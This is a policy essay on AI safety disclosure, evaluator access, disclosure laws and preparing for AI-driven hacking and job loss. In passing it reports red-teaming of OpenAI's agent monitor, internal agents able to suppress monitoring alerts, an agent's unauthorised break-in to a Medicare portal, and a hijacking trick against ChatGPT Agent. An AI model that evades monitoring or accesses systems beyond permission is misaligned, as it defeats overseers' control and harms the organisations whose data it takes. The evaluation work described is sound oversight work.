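A company's planned release dates would be better evidence, if it set them before the problem arose. Of these models, only GPT-6.1 Astra has a reported planned date, October 2026. A more direct measure of the delay would be the wait until OpenAI releases a model that is at least as capable and passes the tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

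## Does publishing safety information help or weaken a leader?

Whether publishing safety information helps or weakens a leader depends mostly on what the leader publishes. A rival developer learns almost nothing from a warning that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's network, but the hospital benefits from it. A training recipe greatly helps the rival and is of little use to the hospital.

| Kind of information | Example | Who gains most | Use to a rival |
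|---|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Scores on hacking tests | Defenders and regulators, who learn what to prepare for, and customers | Shows what is possible and how far behind the rival is |
| Safety methods | How a company monitors its agents | Regulators and other developers | Safeguards to copy |
| Incidents | An agent's break-in at another organisation | The victim and other defenders | Very little |
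| Technical details | Training methods or model parameters | Rivals and outside researchers | Helps to build a similar model |

"Leader" here means a company, except where the worry is that China learns something, when it means the United States.

The amount of detail matters too. METR's *Updates* (2026) reports that one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. The public can safely know that the weaknesses existed, but publishing a full description before OpenAI fixed them would have helped anyone who wanted to evade the monitoring.

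### What the laws require

In the United States, the binding disclosure rules come from the states. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported them because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly which risks would appear. Detailed safety rules might have missed the important ones, while disclosure would produce evidence for better rules later. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to make outside testing compulsory and let the government block releases.

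| Rules | What the public sees | What the authorities receive |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Incidents within 72 hours |
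| EU rules for general-purpose models | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk assessments and serious incidents |
| China's generative AI rules | A list of registered services, and labels on AI-generated content | A security assessment before public release |

Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, adds outside audits. The EU also makes developers explain their models' abilities and limits to companies that build products on them.

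SB 53's main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. These companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, so the law mostly covers the first three kinds of information and leaves technical details private. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. OpenAI, with annual revenue of $40 billion, takes in that amount about every 13 minutes, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent.

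The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. Under an executive order of June 2026, it asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The framework for these reviews was confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump in September to publish it. The government can learn that a model is dangerous from a secret review, but such a review can't do much for public trust because outsiders don't know what passing it means.

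### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

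IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the accord's promise to give the public confidence in the technology. But the auditors report to the board committee, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits that used very different tests, and customers would have no way to compare them.

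CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could see much more than a company publishes without passing it on to rivals. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

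OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Depending on the job, they are allowed to see material including source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research, for example, will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

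The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Apollo's team has four months. Transluce, which is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, has six weeks and cannot publish results about models used only inside the company. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

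Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

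Even a good evaluation gives the public a conclusion more than a way to check it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that this part relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including an internal survey of how staff use its models. Reviews also arrive late. On 5 November, METR published its review of the same section of Anthropic's August report, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5.

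### Publishing who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a way to disclose more without helping rivals build anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish how it makes decisions instead of what its models can do. It would release:

- a governance map, showing who can stop a training run or a release and who can overrule them;
- a summary of each important decision, naming the person responsible and noting whether anyone challenged it;
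- two "clocks" for each generation of models, one for the time it took to build and one for the time an independent team took to check it;
- a rule, set in advance, for which checks must be finished before the next step.

One laboratory could do all this alone, without slowing down. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect the first laboratory to do so to face some administrative burden and some harm to its reputation. They also want outside supervisors who can stop a laboratory, but would introduce them later, first through a contract and eventually through a law.

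The proposal would give rivals slightly more information than its designers suggest. If a company published how long it took to build several generations of models, a competitor could estimate when the next one was due, though this is far less useful than a training method. The greater weakness is that a company could publish an impressive map of who can call a stop, even if those people never do. The paper therefore asks for evidence that someone has used or tested each stop, or a plain admission that nobody has.

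### Chinese practice and the public indices

Chinese rules require companies to give most safety information to the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the names of registered services but not their security assessments. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Readers can use these labels to see where a picture came from, but not to find out whether the model can help someone attack a network.

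Chinese developers publish a great deal about how their models work, often including the parameters, but less about their models' dangerous abilities. DeepSeek did include safety tests of R1 with its paper in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model.

Two indices from December 2025 assess AI companies differently. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 items it discloses, such as the sources of its training data. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, outside experts grade companies in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing.

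| Company | Transparency Index, out of 100 | Safety Index grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D− |
| Meta | 31 | D− |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− |
| xAI | 14 | D |

DeepSeek comes within three points of OpenAI on Stanford's transparency index but gets a much lower safety grade. The index gives points for publishing technical details, while the safety graders look for evidence that a company manages dangerous abilities. The graders rely heavily on public documents, so a company that does good safety work in private will score worse than it deserves.

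The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, though the questions and the list of companies also changed. The leading developers evidently don't expect to lose many customers by disclosing less. IBM scored highest, with 95 points, but is far from the frontier, so transparency alone does not win the market.

### Does disclosure slow the leader?

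Companies rarely say what compliance costs them, so the best available figures cover related work. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Over a year that would be

$500,000 × 365 ≈ $183 million,

or less than half a percent of revenue at $40 billion a year. Almost all of this pays for finding incidents, which a careful company would want to do anyway. Writing them up for a regulator should cost far less.

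Delay could matter more than money, but the state disclosure laws don't make a company wait for permission to release a model. The federal request for a month's access could have a larger effect. If it postponed every American release by a month, a lead of six to eight months in released models would shrink by an eighth to a sixth. The lead would shrink only once, not again with each new model, and companies could keep using the models for research while they waited.

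The most serious drawback of publishing safety information may be legal. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which Attorney General Rob Bonta called one of 80 known incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and unfair competition. Bonta complains of a "lack of transparency", but he also uses OpenAI's disclosures against it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cited the company's admission that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts.

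OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. Whether or not that is fair, a company lawyer who reads the complaint may well advise publishing less. Voluntary disclosure can put an honest company at a disadvantage. Requiring every developer to disclose incidents would reduce this disadvantage, though companies that looked harder for incidents would still have more to report.

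### Does safety build trust, and does trust speed adoption?

Comparing China and the United States seems to support this claim at first. In The Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang cites a Stanford figure that 84 percent of Chinese people are optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. An earlier edition of Stanford's AI Index, using a 2024 Ipsos survey, found that 83 percent of Chinese respondents and 39 percent of Americans thought AI products did more good than harm.

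Safety rules are only one possible reason for Chinese optimism about AI. Wang points out that Beijing has avoided the talk of mass unemployment and human extinction that American laboratories have spread. Americans also blame data centres for higher electricity bills, and candidates who campaigned against the centres won seats in the November midterms. Chinese respondents may be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes. In the Ipsos survey, Indonesia and Thailand were nearly as optimistic as China, at 80 and 77 percent, although neither had comparable AI rules.

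Optimism about AI is also a poor predictor of how many people use it, since Microsoft estimates that a larger share of Americans than of Chinese people use AI. People use tools they distrust if the tools save them time or their employer requires it.

The claim is more plausible for businesses that must justify what they buy. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites. An attacker who combined these flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. A bank would have good reason to want that fixed before it gave the agent access to its accounts. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) claims that such work increases adoption, but it gives no sales figures, and OpenAI benefits if customers believe the claim.

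### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

OpenAI's handling of a break-in at an Australian government website shows how staying silent about a safety incident can do harm. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

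OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days later. After another 29 days, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for tips from the public. The agency opened the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days, so the Australian government caused some of the delay.

The 54-day delay was a failure of monitoring, but OpenAI chose the 29-day delay. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that the company had wanted more facts first. Meanwhile, the agency could not repair a flaw it didn't know about. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no sign that the model reached patients' records, but a criminal who found the same flaw might have reached them.

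The new American laws might not have helped. SB 53 defines a critical incident mainly by death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so the theft of a table of statistics would not qualify. It also has developers report incidents to California rather than to the victim. A useful reporting rule would cover unauthorised access even when nobody is hurt, and would require the developer to tell the affected organisation.

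Kwon apologised in person on 6 October, and the government set up a task force and began considering compulsory incident reports. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had objected specifically to the delay. It also cites a survey in which 44 percent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity. But the survey dates from August, before the public knew about the breach, so it cannot measure how much trust OpenAI lost.

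Anthropic's head of safeguards told the inquiry that his company would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner." He had an obvious interest in the contrast with OpenAI, and Anthropic had not found any such case in Australia. Kwon agreed that nobody might have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not sent its email. The best argument for a deadline that binds every company is that one in OpenAI's position may be tempted to say nothing. OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a deadline.

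## How can a country prepare for disruption before a capability spreads?

Services Australia could not repair its portal until OpenAI reported the flaw. Even a prompt warning helps only if there is time to act on it, and for a dangerous new AI capability, that time is called the preparation window.

For hacking, the preparation period began in April 2026 with the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. It ended in stages, as the public got GPT-5.5 within 23 days and the less reliable, open-weight Kimi K3 after 100 days. OpenAI could still block suspicious GPT-5.5 customers, but nobody can stop users from removing an open-weight model's safeguards.

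Early forecasts overestimated how long countries would have to prepare before a capability spreads. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reports that Anthropic expects rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, although GPT-5.5 was already available by then.

### Adapting to a capability that will spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe five steps that lead to damage. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a harmful way, the use does some initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most AI safety policy tries to change which capabilities developers build and who gets them. Adaptation takes the spread as given and tries to reduce the damage in three ways:

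- avoid harmful use, for example through agreements that make it easier to prosecute hackers abroad;
- defend against attempts, for example with AI tools that protect networks;
- remedy the harm, for example with spare equipment and repair plans for a power grid.

Bernardi and colleagues favour more adaptation because a given AI capability becomes cheaper to reproduce over time. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a rule covering every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually have to cover individuals.

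Helen Toner makes a similar argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, using uranium as a comparison. If the amount needed for a bomb kept falling, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even nuclear controls, which rely on a physical bottleneck, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

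Toner calls the window before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and suggests that developers can lengthen it by delaying wide release for a while, and researchers by forecasting the capability. She concedes that the buffer may still be too short if AI advances very quickly, and that the approach does little about AI that escapes human control.

Events since then support both Toner's argument and her worry. She wrote that a capability often takes a couple of years to go from a world-class computing cluster to a laptop, but hacking ability spread within months. Forecasting added little time to prepare, since Mythos Preview exceeded the trend that UK AISI had estimated in February.

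### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose equivalent open-weight models arrive 120 days after a capability first appears, while finding, fixing and installing repairs takes 150 days. Then

days exposed = finding + fixing + installing − window = 20 + 40 + 90 − 120 = 30.

A country can shorten any of the three steps, but the costs differ:

| Step | Days now | Most days it could save | Cost per day saved | Exposure left after the full saving |
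|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 20 | 10 | $3 million | 20 days |
| Fixing them | 40 | 20 | $2 million | 10 days |
| Installing the fixes | 90 | 60 | $0.5 million | None |

Installing fixes is the cheapest step to shorten. In this invented example, cutting 30 days from installation costs $15 million and removes the exposure, while cutting the same 30 days from finding and fixing flaws costs $70 million. There is good reason to expect the same order in practice. AI has already made finding flaws fast, so there is less time left to save there. Fixing them requires programmers who know the code, and they are scarce. Software that installs updates automatically already exists, and many owners only have to turn it on.

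Holding the first model back for another 30 days would not necessarily help, because the company holding it does not control when someone else publishes an equivalent.

### Who received early access

Anthropic's programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, started with about 50 partners. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Their agreements at first limited what they could tell others, but Anthropic relaxed those limits in May. In early June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, from sectors such as energy, water and health care.

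OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May. One part of it, Patch the Planet, pairs security researchers with the volunteers who maintain open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse). Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* reports that in the first week the researchers worked with 19 projects and raised 51 issues, of which 19 were soon fixed.

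Starting with big software companies made sense, since one repair by Microsoft can protect millions of customers. But those customers have to install it first, and few of them were in either programme.

Both developers also gain commercially. The Decoder points out that Anthropic sells a product that scans code for flaws, and so sells protection against the kind of model it warns about.

### Many flaws found, few repaired

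Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and repairs to those projects lagged. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers checked 1,752 that it had rated serious and confirmed that 91 percent were real, though only 62 percent were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75.

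It was early, since the industry normally gives maintainers 90 days. But the wave of repairs that Anthropic expected did not come in the next five months. The company's dashboard listed 97 repairs across all severities in May (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November it listed 217, while possible flaws had risen to 37,966, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws and 15 repairs to the dashboard.

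Anthropic lists repairs for 217 of the roughly 5,100 distinct flaws it had reported, or about 4 percent. That is a fairer measure than dividing 217 by all 37,966 findings, which gives 0.6 percent, because nobody has checked most of those findings or told a maintainer about them. The true share is probably higher than 4 percent. VulnCheck, a security company that has criticised the project from the start, traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of repairs on Anthropic's own list. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

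The 1,654 findings that Anthropic has marked as duplicates are also ambiguous. VulnCheck treats them as a failure because someone else had already found the flaws. If that person was another defender, the flaw may already be fixed. But an attacker can also find a flaw that two defenders can find independently.

People are the bottleneck in reviewing the security flaws that AI finds. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that by 8 October Anthropic's model had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which the company had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. That is roughly 1,000 a month since Glasswing's launch. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two more years, even if the model found nothing new.

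Anthropic responded by letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, which shifts the work of checking to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 25 reports and rejected 19 because they weren't security flaws. The other six were minor. Six of 25 is far below the 94 percent of checked findings that Anthropic claims are real, but curl is an unusual case because it had already taken part in OpenAI's programme, so the easier flaws may already have been found.

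Software flaws get fixed faster when the people who find them own the code. Anthropic says its business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A government that wants more repairs could therefore pay maintainers, or lend them engineers, before it pays for looking for more flaws.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in June that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect asked people to trust it. Keeping unrepaired flaws secret makes sense, but it also makes it hard to tell whether they were worth the maintainers' time. VulnCheck found only two of its 442 flaws in real attacks, which could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the repairs came in time.

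### What the PHP flaw showed

PHP, the widely used website software, was the clearest test of a full repair. Its maintainers had known about an underlying weakness since at least 2024 but left it open because each possible fix had drawbacks and nobody saw a practical way to exploit it. In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026), the PHP Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed its decision process and lack of resources.

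On 30 July 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools at the PHP foundation's request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that Calif found a usable flaw on 11 August and that the foundation published fixes on 21 October.

| Step | Time in the PHP case |
|---|---|
| Finding | 12 days |
| Fixing | 71 days |
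| Installing, where a hosting company manages PHP | 2 days for 96 percent of sites |
| Installing, where owners run their own cloud servers | 14 days for 23 percent of sites |

The last two rows come from IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't*, which tracked 87,865 websites on recent versions of PHP. Sites on the managed networks were safe about 85 days after the search began. Most of the self-run servers still appeared vulnerable after 97 days, and more than half of the updates IPinfo saw there came in the first two days, so waiting longer would not have helped much. IPinfo sees only the version a server reports, and some suppliers repair PHP without changing the version number, so the true shares of patched servers are higher. It found signs that these hidden repairs explain little of the difference between managed networks and self-run servers.

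Older software made things worse. According to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*, about 24 million of the 43 million PHP services that revealed their version were running PHP 8.1 or older a few days after the release. These versions had no ready-made official update, and only about 8.8 million vulnerable services could install one. The rest would have needed their old software replaced years earlier, so an 85-day warning would have come too late.

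Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded attempts to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix. Nobody has explained how the attacker knew about them. Early disclosures on 20 October forced the foundation to publish a day ahead of schedule.

Early warning lets hosting companies test a fix beforehand, so they can install it faster, but each extra person who knows about a flaw may leak it. After the PHP case, OpenAI proposed telling people in stages, giving priority to organisations that protect many others and need time to act. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) notes that OpenAI is still asking how long the secrecy should last.

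The security firm Wiz also independently used AI to find the flaws, so others would probably have found them before long. This weakens a possible objection that the search created the danger because the weakness was harmless until someone could use it.

The damage so far seems limited. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no large wave of attacks. The precautions themselves caused disruption, because some government sites in Britain, Finland and Japan went offline. The FBI had advised taking down any site whose owner could not update it at once, according to CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug*.

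IPinfo's other cases suggest that owners act when they face a deadline or an attack. When Chrome was about to stop trusting a security certificate that many American universities used, the share of checked university addresses that relied on it fell from 88 to 9 percent in a week. After attacks on supermarket refrigeration in France, owners took about 90 percent of the exposed control panels offline. When a Java fix was published without a deadline or an attack, the number of exposed servers changed by 4 percent in two weeks. A government can set deadlines before an attack, or require hosting companies to update by default.

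Repairs also have to speed up just to keep pace with new flaws. In October and November, more than 17,000 new flaws a month entered the American national database, about four times the 2025 average. But rushed repairs can break systems. The director of national intelligence said that patching had kept some systems from coming back during an outage at the National Security Agency in November.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring, before AI risks arrive, how well a society could cope with them. The share of servers patched within two weeks of a fix's release would be a good measure of readiness for hacking, and any country could start collecting it now.

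### Work: more warning, less certainty

Someone can do damage with a new hacking model on the day they get it, but a model that can do an accountant's work takes longer to displace accountants, because employers need time to reorganise around it. Governments therefore have longer to prepare for job losses than for cyberattacks, but they know much less about what to expect.

The most worrying figure comes from the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This does not mean that 19 percent of these workers lost their jobs, because growth in their peers' employment also widens the gap. If both groups had started at 100 and the peers had grown to 110, the exposed group would be at 89, and about half of the gap would come from the peers' growth. The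 economists report no widespread displacement.

Wu, by contrast, finds no spike in unemployment among graduates. Both findings can be true. Suppose a quarter of young graduates would normally work in exposed jobs, a fifth of those jobs disappear, and four in five of the people affected find other work or go back to college. Graduate unemployment then rises by

25% × 20% × 20% = 1 percentage point,

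which is easy to miss in a normal year's ups and downs. Those who took worse jobs would still have lost something that the unemployment rate does not show.

Remote work is a rival explanation for the gap. Programming and customer support are highly exposed to AI, but people can also do them from home, and beginners are harder to train remotely. Employers might have cut junior hiring for that reason even without AI. Researchers could test this by comparing office-based jobs that AI can do with remote jobs that AI does badly. If AI explains the gap, young workers would do worse in the first group.

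If AI is causing the gap, it will probably grow as models improve, but if remote work is the cause, subsidies for on-the-job training might close it. For now, the Stanford result is a good reason to collect better data but a weak basis for a large permanent programme.

### What displaced workers can count on

In both countries, a worker who loses a job to AI depends mainly on general labour law, most of it older than language models:

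| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of mass layoffs | 60 days, from larger employers | 30 days |
| Severance pay | No federal requirement | Usually a month's pay per year worked |
| Unemployment benefit | Up to 26 weeks in most states | Up to 24 months, but low, and many migrant workers get none |
| In the national AI plan | Retraining and a research centre on AI and jobs | Training and assessments of AI's risk to jobs |

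The plans in the last row contain few commitments, and neither creates a benefit for people displaced by AI. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 directs the Labor Department to pay for rapid retraining out of money it already controls, "where appropriate." China's AI Plus plan calls for officials to assess the risk to jobs and steer innovation towards fields that create jobs.

China does more to make dismissal difficult. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published a ruling that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker just because AI had taken over the job. Rules like this give people time, if employers obey them. But severance and notice only protect people who already have jobs, and the Stanford gap concerns people starting their careers, many of whom may never have been hired. Strict dismissal rules could make employers more reluctant to hire them.

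Amodei proposes more, including tax incentives to keep staff, training grants and wage insurance, which pays part of the lost income when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If insurance covered half of the loss, a worker who went from $60,000 to $44,000 would receive $8,000 a year. This too would miss graduates who were never hired for the better-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, perhaps paid for by taxes on the companies concerned or on capital gains. Amodei heads Anthropic, which profits from automation but could also have to pay these taxes.

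His most useful suggestion for now may be better statistics. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but only governments can link that use to payrolls and tax records.

### Is preparation without deployment guesswork?

The objection to preparing early is that nobody knows what to prepare for until people use a technology. Amodei concedes much of this when he argues for starting with disclosure laws instead of detailed safety rules. PHP's maintainers had to guess how urgent their flaw was, and they wrongly decided that it could wait.

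Limited deployment corrects many guesses about a capability's effects. Within about six weeks of giving its model to some 50 partners, Anthropic had learned that repairing flaws was harder than finding them. PHP's maintainers learned from a few researchers with a strong model how dangerous a flaw in PHP was.

How much a small group can teach depends on how common a problem is. If a problem affects one organisation in 20, the chance that at least one of 50 randomly chosen partners meets it is

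1 − (1 − 1 ÷ 20)^50 ≈ 92%.

If a problem affects one in 1,000 organizations, the chance that at least one partner encounters it is 5 percent, and 200 partners would raise that only to 18 percent. The partners were also far from a random sample. Apple and Google have large security teams, so their experience is a poor guide to that of a small clinic with a server nobody has updated since 2022.

Trials are less informative about jobs and wages. A trial in 50 companies can show which tasks a model does well and whether staff keep their jobs for a year. It cannot show what happens to wages when every competitor adopts the same model, or whether new companies hire the people old ones let go, because those effects appear only once the model is widely used.

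Some preparation is useful even if a country predicts the wrong disruption. Automatic updates protect a server from software flaws whether people or AI find them. A benefits office that can pay new claimants within a week helps in a recession, whatever its cause.
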